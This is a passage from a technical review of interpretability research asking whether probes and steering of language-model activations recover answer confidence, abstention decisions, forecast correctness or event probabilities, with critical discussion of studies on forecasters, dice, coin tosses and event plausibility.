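These features indicate familiarity more than answer confidence. They respond to a name, in some prompts before the model has read the rest of the question, so they can't distinguish an easy fact about a famous player from an obscure fact about the same player. They would also be a poor guide to how likely an event is, since a model is sure to recognise the name "Vesuvius" whether or not Vesuvius will erupt this year.

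Ferrando and colleagues then looked for features that separated right answers from wrong ones just before the model replied. The best feature in an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B, did this with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was most active in passages about undisclosed or unknown facts, such as a fire whose cause investigators had not yet found. A feature that represents something being unknown could predict the model's errors without representing any probability.

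Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues consider their low scores for "I don't know" consistent with these findings. Ashuach and colleagues cite later work by Tamoyan and colleagues (2025), who found that simple linear projections of the residual stream can predict whether a model will recall a fact correctly.

### Confidence and the decision to abstain

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* examines confidence in a particular answer rather than familiarity with a name. Its four-phase experiment used 1,000 difficult factual questions, each with four options, to test whether models decline to answer when their confidence is low.

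In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four options. GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly. The researchers recorded the token probability of the chosen option and the confidence the model stated afterwards. They used other questions to rescale the token probability and improve its calibration.

In the second phase, the models could choose a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o did so on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose to 69.1%. The rescaled token probability from the first phase predicted these decisions. An increase of 0.1 made abstention about 12 percentage points less likely, and the model was equally likely to answer or abstain when the probability was about 0.77. The researchers also measured the difficulty of each question by how often GPT-4o answered it correctly over 20 runs with the options in different orders. Confidence had about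 ten times as large an effect on abstention as difficulty did.

The third phase used steering, which requires access to a model's activations, so the researchers switched to Gemma 3 27B. They averaged the activations from 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its chosen option to abstaining, and separately from 25 on which the preference was weak, then took the difference between the two averages. All 50 answers were correct, so the resulting vector could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of the questions. Steering towards low confidence raised this to as much as 66.5%, and steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7% between the two extremes.

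The researchers estimate that 67% of the steering effect came from moving probability between abstention and the four answers, and 26% from a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. They conclude that confidence drives abstention. Steering clearly changed the decision, but it is less clear that the vector represents answer confidence. The researchers had chosen the 50 questions by comparing the probability of an answer with the probability of abstaining, so the vector may instead represent the decision to abstain. The 67% figure has a similar weakness, because the model always gave its most probable reply and so abstained exactly when abstention was more probable than every answer. The second phase is stronger evidence that confidence drives abstention, because the researchers measured confidence before abstention was an option.

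In the fourth phase, they told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a given threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, but it was far too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half of the time at a threshold of only about 46%. The confidence measured in the first phase still predicted whether it abstained, with an effect about as large as the threshold's.

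Stated confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models tested, even after controlling for token probability. The two measures were only weakly correlated (0.3 to 0.4), and stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model's decision to abstain therefore seems to depend on more than one internal signal.

Linear probes of Gemma's activations just before it answered support this. They explained 58% of the variation in the rescaled token probability and 39% of the variation in stated confidence, but they separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59. After the researchers accounted for both confidence measures, the remaining correctness signal could not predict abstention (AUROC 0.51). In this experiment, the activations predicted the model's apparent confidence much better than its correctness, and a probe trained on one label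 would not have recovered the other.

The same probes found almost nothing at the end of the question, before the model had read the four options. In *No Answer Needed*, by contrast, activations at the end of the question predicted whether the model would answer correctly. One likely reason is that confidence in a multiple-choice answer depends heavily on the alternatives, since a hard question becomes easy if three of the four options are absurd.

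Steering in these two studies changed how often models refused or abstained, how they answered when asked whether they knew a name, and how much probability they put on each option. All the questions had settled answers, so the results don't show how steering would affect the probability a model states for an uncertain event. That effect should depend on what the direction represents. Suppose a model normally gives one event a 30% probability and another 70%. If steering raises the model's confidence in its answers, which are "No" for the first event and "Yes" for the second, the probabilities should move apart, perhaps to 20% and 80%. If steering raises event credence, both probabilities should go up.

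## What have probes of forecasting models recovered?

Sarfati and colleagues, at the companies Goodfire and Eternis, trained correctness probes on forecasts of real events, whereas most of the probes discussed so far dealt with settled facts. Whether an answer was right therefore depended on what happened next. Their main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, is a version of Qwen3-8B that Eternis trained further to forecast. The questions came from OpenForesight, a set of open-ended questions that Chandak and colleagues generated from news articles. For example, one asks which court will hold the first hearing for a rapper charged with a terror offence, and the correct answer was Westminster Magistrates' Court. Most prompts also include about five news articles retrieved for the question. The model reasons in writing, gives a short answer and states the probability that this answer is correct.

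A second language model labeled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the outcome, so that "the FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" would count as the same answer.

A probe often reads the activations at a single token. Sarfati and colleagues instead pooled the activations from all N token positions up to a chosen point in the text. They tried three ways of doing this:

- mean pooling: (1/N) Σ x(i)
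- attention pooling: Σ w(i) x(i), where the weights w(i) are a softmax of the products x(i) · q
- covariance pooling: (1/N) Σ (Lᵀx(i)) (Rᵀx(i))ᵀ

Here x(i) is the activation vector at position i, and q, L and R are learned in training. In covariance pooling, L and R each reduce the vector to 64 numbers. The probe multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other and averages the products over the text. This picks up features that tend to be active together. For example, suppose a text has two tokens, and two features that are each 1 when active and 0 when inactive. If both features are active only at the first token, their average product is 0.5. If one is active only at the first token and the other only at the second, it is 0. Each feature's own average is 0.5 in both cases. All three methods end with a weighted sum that gives a probability, but only mean pooling makes a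 strictly linear probe.

Sarfati and colleagues fitted probes at all 36 layers and at seven points, from the end of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. Their main results come from a covariance probe at layer 21, applied at the end of the reasoning. They seem to have chosen this probe by its results on the test questions, which would slightly inflate its scores.

### Better calibration, similar ranking

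The test had 302 questions, each answered ten times. Sarfati and colleagues repeated the experiment with two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, using different probes and a version of the questions with more relevant articles.

| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated probability | ECE, probe | ECE, stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
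| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

For the Eternis model, the probe and the stated probability ranked right answers above wrong ones equally well, but the probe was better calibrated. The model was overconfident when it stated a high probability. Answers it assigned a probability of about 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those it assigned about 0.75 were right 44% of the time.

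Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the activations hold a calibrated signal that the model's stated probability distorts. The calibration figures alone are weak evidence for this, because the probe was trained on thousands of answers marked right or wrong and the stated probabilities were not corrected in the same way. Correcting the stated probabilities without changing their order, for example by replacing every 0.93 with 0.70, would leave their AUROC at 0.76 and could remove much of their calibration error. A correction of this kind in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) reduced the calibration error of Qwen3-32B's forecasts on yes/no questions from 0.111 to 0.040.

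However, such corrections may not carry over to new kinds of question. When Dai and colleagues applied theirs to questions from Kalshi, the error rose from 0.097 to 0.141. The probe carried over better. Its calibration error stayed below that of the stated probability on sports questions (0.064 against 0.089) and on questions from Al Jazeera (0.140 against 0.178), although 0.140 is still a large error.

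The evidence that a probe can recover something the stated probability lacks is stronger for the two GLM models, because their probes also ranked answers better than the stated probability did. Part of that advantage could have come from the written reasoning, which sometimes contained a draft of the answer or of the probability. After Sarfati and colleagues removed these cases, the probe's AUROC was still 0.110 higher for GLM-4.5-Air (95% confidence interval 0.069 to 0.149) and 0.055 higher for GLM-4.7-Flash, though the second interval included zero. Probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance.

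### Could it be an event-probability probe?

Because these are open questions, a probe output of 0.7 for the answer "Westminster Magistrates' Court" could mean confidence in the answer or the probability that the hearing takes place there. The probe's calibration supports both interpretations equally. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports a strict version of the same problem. The study gave language models sequences produced by processes with hidden states and used linear probes to recover the probability of each state. For one process, called Mess3, the state probabilities and next-token probabilities are linearly equivalent, so a linear probe cannot distinguish between them.

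Sarfati and colleagues present their probe as a measure of whether a forecast is correct. They don't claim that it recovers the model's credence in an event. A reader could infer that from the form of the questions, but several of their results make the inference less convincing.

Probes applied at the end of the prompt already had an AUROC of about 0.76. The model has not named an event at that point, so all ten forecasts for a question get the same score. Such a probe can estimate at most P(IK), the model's overall chance of answering the question correctly, and not the likelihood of any one event.

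Sarfati and colleagues report that discrimination improved somewhat as the reasoning went on, but the main probe, which reads all the reasoning, also has an AUROC of about 0.76. Much of its success may therefore come from telling easy questions from hard ones. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested for this in models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, activations added little to a measure of question difficulty when comparing answers across different questions, but they could still separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Sarfati and colleagues calculated AUROC over all their forecasts together, so their figure mixes these two abilities.

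News articles in the prompt provide another cue. The Eternis model answered 86–94% of questions correctly when the prompt mentioned the correct answer, and 26–33% when it didn't. Sarfati and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model uses the information it has instead of guessing. A probe could therefore also predict correctness by detecting that an article names a suitable candidate answer, even if that signal contains no estimate of how likely any event is.

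A rough calculation suggests that this cue can't explain the whole result. Suppose 100 of 1,000 prompts mention the right answer, and the model answers 90 of these and 270 of the other 900 correctly. A perfect detector of these mentions would flag 90 of the 360 right answers and 10 of the 640 wrong ones. Its AUROC would be only 0.62, because it couldn't rank the 900 prompts that don't mention the answer.

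The same method worked on mathematics. Sarfati and colleagues trained new probes on about 4,000 problems and tested them on harder competition problems, reading the activations just before the final answer. For the original Qwen3-8B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.89, against 0.75 for a measure based on the probabilities of the tokens in the response. For a version they had trained to state calibrated confidence, the AUROCs were 0.93 and 0.87. In that version, however, stated confidence had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe after recalibration, 0.125 against 0.143.

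A competition mathematics problem involves no future event, so a probe can predict whether the model's answer is correct without recovering how likely the model thinks an event is. The forecasting probe may still have found a different signal from the mathematics probes, because each was trained on its own kind of question. A more informative test would be to apply the forecasting probe to mathematics problems without retraining it. If it still ranked right answers above wrong ones, it would have to be using something more general than the likelihood of news events.

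### Answers fixed before the reasoning

Sarfati and colleagues measured how much of a forecast a larger model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, has formed before it reasons. They inserted an empty reasoning section after the prompt, so the model had to answer at once. On 67% of the test questions, it gave the answer it most often gave after reasoning. Its stated confidence also hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two conditions. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. The model may therefore already have a favoured answer to be confident about at the end of the prompt, which would help explain why probes succeed that early.

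They then took the eight most probable immediate answers to each question and calculated the entropy of their probabilities. After reasoning, the model was right on about 56% of the questions in the lowest-entropy third, 39% in the middle third and 13% in the highest. These figures imply that knowing only which third a question belongs to would give an AUROC of about 0.71. The comparison with the probe's 0.76 is loose, since the probe was fitted to the smaller model, but it suggests a simple rival explanation, which is that the probe may largely recover how concentrated the response distribution is.

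A model's response distribution need not match its credences, as earlier examples showed. The smaller model's stated probability didn't closely track its response distribution. When Sarfati and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0, the share of samples giving the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, while the average stated probability stayed near 50%. Accuracy also stayed at about 37% until the temperature passed 1.6. The probe could therefore be tracking the spread of answers, the stated probability or some third quantity that correlates with both.

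### Changing the evidence

When a probe is compared across different questions, it may be responding only to the type of question. Sarfati and colleagues also kept the question the same and changed the evidence. They removed one news article at a time from the prompts for 354 questions, which gave 1,303 comparisons. In a separate experiment, they added a misleading article written by Claude to each of 489 prompts. They recorded how much the model's stated probability and the output of an attention probe at layer 20 each changed.

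Over all 1,792 cases, the size of the change in the probe's output had a rank correlation of 0.565 with the size of the change in the stated probability. The two moved in the same direction in 83.6% of cases. The output of a probe that detected only the type of question would not have moved at all. This adds to the earlier results, but answer confidence and event credence should both respond to evidence, so the experiments aren't evidence for one over the other.

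They also don't hold the event fixed, because the stated probability refers to whatever answer the model gives after the change. Suppose a model answers "Westminster" at 0.6, then reads a false report that the hearing has moved and answers "the Old Bailey" at 0.8. Its answer confidence has risen, but its credence in a hearing at Westminster might have fallen to 0.1. In this experiment, this would count as a rise, and a probe whose output also rose would be tracking confidence in the current answer. On 81% of the questions, the model adopted the false evidence and cited it openly, so changes of this kind may have been common.

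False evidence could also make the model more confident in a wrong answer. If the probe's output rose with that confidence, the probe would be tracking the model's own assessment, even though its training labels recorded the truth. The combined figures don't show how often this happened, but the probe's overall agreement with the stated probability is some evidence that it recovers a state of the model in addition to the difficulty of the question.

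Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a lie detector because evidence sometimes changed the forecast without being reflected in the written reasoning. Removing an article moved the stated probability by more than 0.05 in 460 comparisons, and in 107 of these the reasoning changed no more than it would between repeated runs. The probe's output moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of those 107 cases. "Lie detector" is a strong name for this, because the model's stated probability did change and only its explanation didn't reflect the missing article.

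### Predicting the event instead of the answer's correctness

Yes/no questions would help distinguish answer confidence from event probability, because a confident "No" should give a high reading on a correctness probe and a low one on an event-probability probe. Researchers don't yet seem to have probed a forecaster's activations on yes/no questions about real events, although a suitable model and set of questions exist. Chandak and colleagues tested their own 8-billion-parameter forecaster on 449 yes/no questions from Metaculus.

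Dai and colleagues come close to this test, since they trained a model on yes/no questions with the event's outcome as the label. They point out that most research on uncertainty in language models concerns whether an answer is correct, whereas in forecasting the desired output is the event's probability. Their questions came from Metaculus and Polymarket, and the 1,614 test questions resolved after the knowledge cutoff of every model tested. A small model, Llama-3.2-1B, read each question and a larger model's forecast, then produced a corrected forecast. For forecasts by Claude Sonnet 4, the correction lowered the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125.

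The small model saw only the forecaster's stated probability, and training changed the small model's own weights, so this is not a probe of the forecaster. In a control experiment, the small model read the question without any forecast and still predicted which events would happen with an AUROC of 0.65, close to the 0.655 of Llama-3.3-70B's stated forecasts. A model can evidently infer a good deal about the likely outcome from a question's wording, probably because some kinds of question seldom resolve "Yes". A probe on a forecaster's activations would therefore have to score clearly above 0.65 on these questions to show that it recovers more than a model can infer from the wording.

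The small model also separates an event's probability from uncertainty about that probability. It outputs a distribution over possible probabilities, built from Beta distributions. For example, Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 0.6, but their standard deviations are about 0.07 and 0.20, so the first represents a firmer estimate of 60%. Training on outcomes alone can't distinguish them, because each event happens once or not at all, so Dai and colleagues also trained on the spread of human forecasts. Forecasts with wider distributions had larger errors. The forecasting models' stated confidence in their own forecasts was a much noisier predictor of error.

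In games, researchers have trained probes on facts about the world instead of the correctness of an answer. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) used Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In one game, the model repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent who picked each action with a fixed, hidden probability. A linear probe predicted those probabilities from the activations just before the model moved. Because the payoffs were random, either action could be the better one against the same opponent, so the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting the model's next move.

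The probe was more accurate than the estimate the model gave when asked. Similar probes were more accurate than the model's answers in four of five tasks, which included guessing an opponent's secret card in a form of poker. Sobotka and colleagues also fitted a linear predictor to the game history in the prompt, to see whether the probe was doing the inference itself. This baseline predicted the opponent's probabilities almost as well as the probe did. That task is the most like estimating an event's probability, but it gives the weakest evidence that the model had computed a probability, because counting past moves is nearly enough to do it. The activations did hold more than the raw history in harder tasks, such as finding the game's equilibrium. Steering activations towards a particular belief only weakly affected what the model played.

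Labels based on real outcomes have a further problem when the model may have read about the events, because a probe could then recover a memory of the outcome. Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Forecasting With LLMs*, looked for sparse features connected with this problem in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B. They compared questions on which a model chose the prediction market's favourite with questions on which it chose an outsider that later won, which suggests hindsight. Only one of the features they found in Gemma, automatically labelled "by and before", proved useful for steering. Strengthening it made the model less likely to use later knowledge when asked, for example, which firms a company would try to buy, but did not reliably change its answers to the market questions. The feature appears to track time, and nothing in the results ties it to the probability of an event.

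*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) trains probes on frozen activations to predict what types of event come next in a story. Even a perfect probe of this kind would recover what happens next in the story, which can differ from what is likely in life. Volcanoes, for example, erupt far more often in stories. Work listed by MCML, a machine-learning centre in Munich, found components in language models that encode political parties. Using these components sometimes predicted people's political preferences better than the models' own output did.

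Future probes could also use labels taken from the model's behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether one hidden number could explain how a model responds to many requests about the same uncertain fact. In one of their three settings, models predicted which of two conditions in a social-science experiment would give the higher average result. For each case, the researchers made 16 requests. Some asked for a probability, while others asked the model to make a decision or take a bet. They assumed a single degree of belief z between 0 and 1, related to each yes/no decision by

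log-odds of choosing "yes" = a + b × log-odds of z

where a and b depend on the request. For the most capable models, a z inferred from some of the replies ranked the others correctly in roughly 80–95% of comparisons. Allowing a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve the predictions. Smolin and Wilder also found that beliefs changed meaningfully as models reasoned, unlike the nearly fixed confidence of the Eternis forecaster.

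Unlike answer confidence, z is signed. Researchers could use z as a probe's label instead of correctness or the eventual outcome. The probe would then learn to predict the credence that best explains the model's choices, including when that credence is low.

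## Can the probability of a dice roll be read from a model's activations?

The probability of a dice roll can be calculated, so an estimate can be compared with the true value. A forecaster's 30% for a news event can't be checked this way, because we see only whether the event happened. The chance of rolling a 5 with one six-sided die is 1/6, and so is the chance that two such dice add up to more than 9, although the second takes more work to calculate. A question's difficulty can therefore vary separately from the event's probability, and a probe that detects only whether the model will answer well would be a poor guide to that probability.

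Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, looked for event probabilities in the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They wanted to know whether these would be more consistent than the probabilities that models state. Zhu and Griffiths had shown in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) that when models answer separate questions about related events, their stated probabilities often break the rules of probability. For example, a model might give 0.3 to rolling a 5 and 0.9 to rolling any other number.

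### Turning an event into its complement

The researchers wrote 1,728 questions about dice and paired each with a question about the complement, the event that happens exactly when the first one doesn't. The complement of "a 5" is "a number other than 5". The dice had between 3 and 17 sides, and the questions covered up to five rolls. Another 480 pairs, for testing, used combinations absent from the training set, such as six rolls of a six-sided die. For each question, they saved the final-layer activations at the last token.

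They then trained an autoencoder on these activations. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation vector as a longer list, this one compresses the vector into just ten numbers, z₁ to z₁₀, called latent variables. A second network, the decoder D, turns the ten numbers back into an activation vector. If e is the activation vector for an event and e′ is the one for its complement, the training has two goals:

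D(z₁, z₂, …, z₁₀) ≈ e

D(−z₁, z₂, …, z₁₀) ≈ e′

The first is the usual goal of an autoencoder. The second requires that flipping the sign of z₁ turn the activation vector for an event into the one for its complement. z₁ therefore has to hold whatever distinguishes the two events, while the other nine variables hold what the events have in common, such as the number of rolls. The training uses neither the true probabilities nor the probabilities given in the model's answers.

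Zhu and colleagues interpret z₁ as the log-odds of the event, ln(p/(1 − p)), because log-odds also change sign between an event and its complement. They convert z₁ to a probability with

P = exp(z₁) / (1 + exp(z₁))

Flipping the sign of z₁ gives exp(−z₁)/(1 + exp(−z₁)), which equals 1/(1 + exp(z₁)), so the two probabilities add up to 1. For example, z₁ = −1.61 gives 0.17 and z₁ = 1.61 gives 0.83. The conversion also includes a scaling factor, which the researchers set to 5 instead of fitting it, so how far the recovered probabilities are from 0.5 depends partly on that choice.

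The sign flip is an advantage over the correctness probes described earlier because it rules out answer confidence as z₁. Answer confidence is the same for an event and its complement, whereas z₁ must change sign between them, as the output of an event-probability probe should.

### Results on new dice

For comparison, Zhu and colleagues asked the model to state each probability as a number between 0 and 1. They measured incoherence as the distance between 1 and the sum of the two probabilities in a pair, so 0.3 and 0.9 would have an incoherence of 0.2. Another comparison rescaled the stated probabilities to add up to 1, which would turn 0.3 and 0.9 into 0.25 and 0.75. These are the results on the 480 test pairs:

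| Method | Correlation with true probability | Mean squared error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.73 | 0.093 | 0.14 |
| Stated probability, rescaled | 0.71 | 0.101 | 0.002 |
| Sign-flip method | 0.73 | 0.101 | 0.04 |
| Autoencoder without the sign flip | 0.72 | 0.114 | 0.35 |
| Linear probe | −0.13 | 0.465 | 0.85 |

The recovered probabilities were much more coherent than the stated ones but no more accurate. A mean squared error of 0.101 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.32, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1. Coherence is easy to achieve. Simple rescaling achieved it without using the activations, and a model that gave 0.5 to every event would be perfectly coherent.

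Most of the coherence comes from the training goal. It isn't perfect because the researchers computed z₁ separately for each question in a pair, and the two values were not exact opposites. On the test dice, an ordinary autoencoder without the sign flip had one variable that followed the true probabilities almost as well as z₁, but its incoherence was far higher. The researchers chose that variable because its sign differed most consistently between events and their complements.

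Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model may lose information when it states a probability in text. However, the model's written answers improved when the researchers put both events in one prompt and let it reason first. Incoherence fell to nearly zero, the correlation with the true probabilities rose to 0.81, and the mean squared error fell to 0.07. These answers were more accurate than the probabilities recovered from the activations on the same test dice.

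### Why the linear probe failed

The linear probe was trained to predict the log-odds of the true probabilities. Its predictions were almost perfect on the training questions, with a correlation of 1.0, but the correlation on new dice was −0.13. A second probe, trained on the probabilities themselves, failed in the same way.

The perfect training fit doesn't show that the activations encode the probability, because the probe has more weights than training examples. It has one weight for each of the 3,584 entries in a Gemma 2 9B activation vector, and the 1,728 pairs supply only 3,456 vectors. Unless some of these vectors are linear combinations of others, some set of weights fits any labels exactly, even random ones.

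The same problem arises in a smaller case with two training vectors, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), labeled 2 and −2. The weights (2 − t, −2 − t, t) reproduce both labels for any value of t. For a new vector, (0, 0, 1), these weights predict t, so the prediction could be any number.

The similarity of the paired activations probably made this worse. In the final layer, the activations for an event and its complement had an average cosine similarity of 0.97, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. To give such similar vectors opposite log-odds, the probe had to put large weights on small differences, and with new dice those differences could produce extreme predictions. The test incoherence of 0.85, out of a maximum of 1, means the probe typically gave an event and its complement probabilities that were both near 0 or both near 1.

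A probe can work well even when it has more dimensions than training examples. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, linear probes for Qwen3.5-9B had 4,096 dimensions and only 1,000 training examples, yet they worked well on 4,000 examples held out from the same sequence. The dice probe's test was harder because its questions were about different dice from those in training. The probe could have failed because it had more weights than examples, because the dice changed, or both. Researchers could separate these causes by testing it on held-out questions about the training dice and by adding a penalty for large weights. Until they do, the result is not evidence that the probability is missing from the activations or that only a nonlinear method can find it.

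### The event's probability or the coming answer?

The sign-flip method didn't use the true probabilities, so it can't have fitted them in this way. But other quantities besides the log-odds of the event also change sign between a question and its complement. The number the model is about to state should move from one side of 0.5 to the other, and a variable that recorded only the wording should change sign too. If z₁ were 1 for every question with "greater than" and −1 for every complement with "at most", the recovered probabilities would be 0.73 and 0.27 for every pair. These are coherent because they sum to 1, but they would not depend on the dice.

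Zhu and colleagues have some evidence against that extreme case. When they used the ten variables to predict features of the questions, z₁ was the main predictor of the true probability, while a different variable was linked to the type of comparison. Wording could still explain part of the result, since "a 5" is usually unlikely and "a number other than 5" usually likely. None of the methods they compared used the wording alone, so it is unclear how much of the 0.73 correlation wording could produce.

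The probe may instead be reading the answer the model is about to give, which is harder to rule out. The activations come from the last layer, at the end of a question that asks for a probability, and the recovered probabilities had a correlation of 0.90 with those the model stated. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, found that such activations can reveal a number before the model has written any of it. They gave Llama-2-7B series of numbers to continue and trained nonlinear probes to predict the average of 100 sampled continuations. For numbers between −1 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.006, compared with 0.035 for guessing the average of the series. The probes also predicted how widely the continuations would vary.

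The published correlations allow a rough check on whether the dice method recovered more than the coming answer. Let R be the recovered probability, S the stated one and T the true one. The correlation between R and S that remains after accounting for T is

[r(R,S) − r(R,T) × r(S,T)] / √([1 − r(R,T)²] × [1 − r(S,T)²])

This correlation is 0.79 on Gemma's test questions, so the recovered probabilities largely shared the errors of the stated ones. Swapping S and T gives the correlation between the recovered and true probabilities after accounting for the stated ones, which is only 0.26. Even this remaining correlation need not come from a separate credence. Each stated probability was a single random draw at temperature 1, whereas the activations determine the whole distribution of numbers the model might write, and the mean of that distribution should be more accurate than one draw.

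Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, using only the training questions. The recovered probabilities were again more coherent than the stated ones, with an incoherence of 0.07 against 0.24, but they were not more accurate. They had a correlation of 0.65 with the true probabilities, compared with 0.67 for the stated ones. The recovered and stated probabilities had a correlation of only 0.56 with each other. By the same calculation as before, the recovered probabilities are here more closely related to the true ones, with a partial correlation of 0.45 after controlling for the stated probabilities. Their partial correlation with the stated probabilities, after controlling for the true ones, is 0.22. Noise in the stated answers may explain some of this difference, since Llama's stated probabilities were less coherent than Gemma's. Comparing z₁ with the average of many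 stated answers would show whether z₁ contains information that the stated answers don't.

The method also can't determine which sign of z₁ means "likely", because reversing the sign for every question would satisfy both training goals equally well. When the researchers applied it to Gemma's layer 25, the recovered probabilities had a correlation of −0.76 with the true ones and −0.87 with the stated ones. The correlations were also negative in the earlier layers they tested. The rules of probability alone don't determine the sign, but someone who already knows that one event is likely can use that event to choose it.

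In most layers, the recovered probabilities followed the stated ones more closely than the true ones. Layer 37 was an exception, with a correlation of 0.80 with the stated probabilities and 0.89 with the true ones. If those figures are right, that layer is the best evidence that the activations contain a more accurate estimate than the model's answer. However, the correlation with the stated probabilities was higher in layers 33 and 40, so the paper may have swapped the two figures for layer 37.

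Zhu and colleagues did not test how changing z₁ affects the model, and they leave this to future work. If the model stated a higher probability after such a change, z₁ would have some influence on the answer, but it could still be either a credence or a plan to write a particular number. To distinguish the two, the change would also have to affect something other than the stated number, such as which of two bets the model accepts.

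### Other experiments with known odds

*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) used bets and steering to study the same Gemma model's risk preferences rather than its probability estimates. The model made 3,000 choices between gambles that paid $0, $50 or $100 with various probabilities. The researchers used these choices to estimate how strongly the model preferred each gamble, then fitted a direction in its activations to those estimates. Steering along this direction made the model more or less willing to choose, for example, an 80% chance of $4,000 over a certain $3,000. A higher credence in winning could have the same effect on that choice. But the test gambles also included losses, and a higher credence in a loss should make the model less willing to choose a gamble. The researchers report a general shift towards taking risks, which fits a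 change in preference better than a change in credence.

In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a small GPT-2 model on more than two million simulated poker hands, then used a nonlinear probe to predict one player's chance of winning from the model's activations. The predictions had a 0.59 correlation with estimates from simulations, and the signal was strongest in the earliest layers. The probe could have decoded the player's cards from the activations and computed part of the chance itself. Fitting a predictor directly to the information in the prompt, as Sobotka and colleagues did for their games, would help test this.

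Another control is to run the same probe on models with different training. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studied three versions of Gemma 2 9B that recommended flights to a user with unknown preferences. After each round, the model learned which flight the user preferred, so Bayes' rule gave an exact probability for every possible preference. The researchers trained linear probes to predict these probabilities and measured the error by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. The lowest error before the final round was 0.25 for a version trained to imitate an ideal Bayesian assistant and 0.40 for one trained on the users' actual choices. In the original model, the probes recovered almost no information about the probabilities. If the probes had been calculating the probabilities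 themselves, they would probably have succeeded there too, because all three versions read the same conversations.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* includes an intervention, which the dice study lacks. For two of the four families of letter-generating processes in the study, probes recovered the probabilities of the hidden states more accurately than is possible from the true next-letter probabilities alone, so they recovered more than the model's next-letter prediction. When the researchers replaced the part of the activations that represented the hidden-state probabilities, the model's predictions moved towards those implied by the new values. Random values had no such effect. The researchers acknowledge that the intervention may have worked through the part of the representation that already determines the next letter.

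For a coin toss, a model may not have a single probability for a probe to find. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured two quantities for the same coin: the probability that the model gave to "heads" as the next outcome, and its stated estimate of how often heads would come up. In Llama-3.1-8B, listing the results of 64 tosses in the prompt strongly affected the next-outcome probability but hardly affected the stated estimate. When the prompt instead stated how often the coin lands heads, the estimate followed that rate and the next-outcome probability barely changed.

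Li and colleagues also steered each model with the difference between its average activations for records with 75% heads and records with 25% heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, this changed the next-outcome probability as much as a real change in the record would, but reversing the steering direction changed the stated estimate by at most 0.005. In the larger Qwen3.8-27B, steering moved the stated estimate about half as much as a real change in the record did.

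The steered probability also responded to new evidence differently from a probability based on a real record. After 16 more tosses, Llama-3.1-8B kept at most 12% of the shift produced by steering, but 42% of the shift produced by a real record. A neutral passage of the same length left the steered shift in place, so the new tosses removed it. Qwen3.8-27B, however, kept at least as large a share of the steered shift as of the shift from a real record.

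## Do activations encode how plausible a described event is?

A model that reads the statement "Someone cooled a drink with snow" isn't answering a question, so any information in its activations about how plausible the event is can't be answer confidence. It could still be the probability of the sentence as text, which is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each token in turn. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of this product.

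Sentences that describe plausible events tend to be more probable, but wording also affects their probability. Changing "The teacher bought the laptop" to "The instructor purchased the computer" barely changes the event described. If each of the three new words is half as probable as the word it replaces, the new sentence is one-eighth as probable.

### Sentence probability as a measure of plausibility

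*Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models give plausible sentences a higher probability than implausible ones. It compared five models, from BERT (2018) to MPT (2023), with people who rated the plausibility of the same sentences. The table shows how often each model and the human raters gave the plausible sentence the higher score.

| Plausible and implausible sentence | People | Models, on average |
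|---|---|---|
| "The teacher bought the laptop" / "The laptop bought the teacher" | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| "The actor won the award" / "The actor won the battle" | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| "The cop arrested the criminal" / "The criminal arrested the cop" | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| "The nanny tutored the boy" / "The boy tutored the nanny" | 0.95 | 0.78 |

Only the first row sets a possible event against an impossible one. The models found it harder to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

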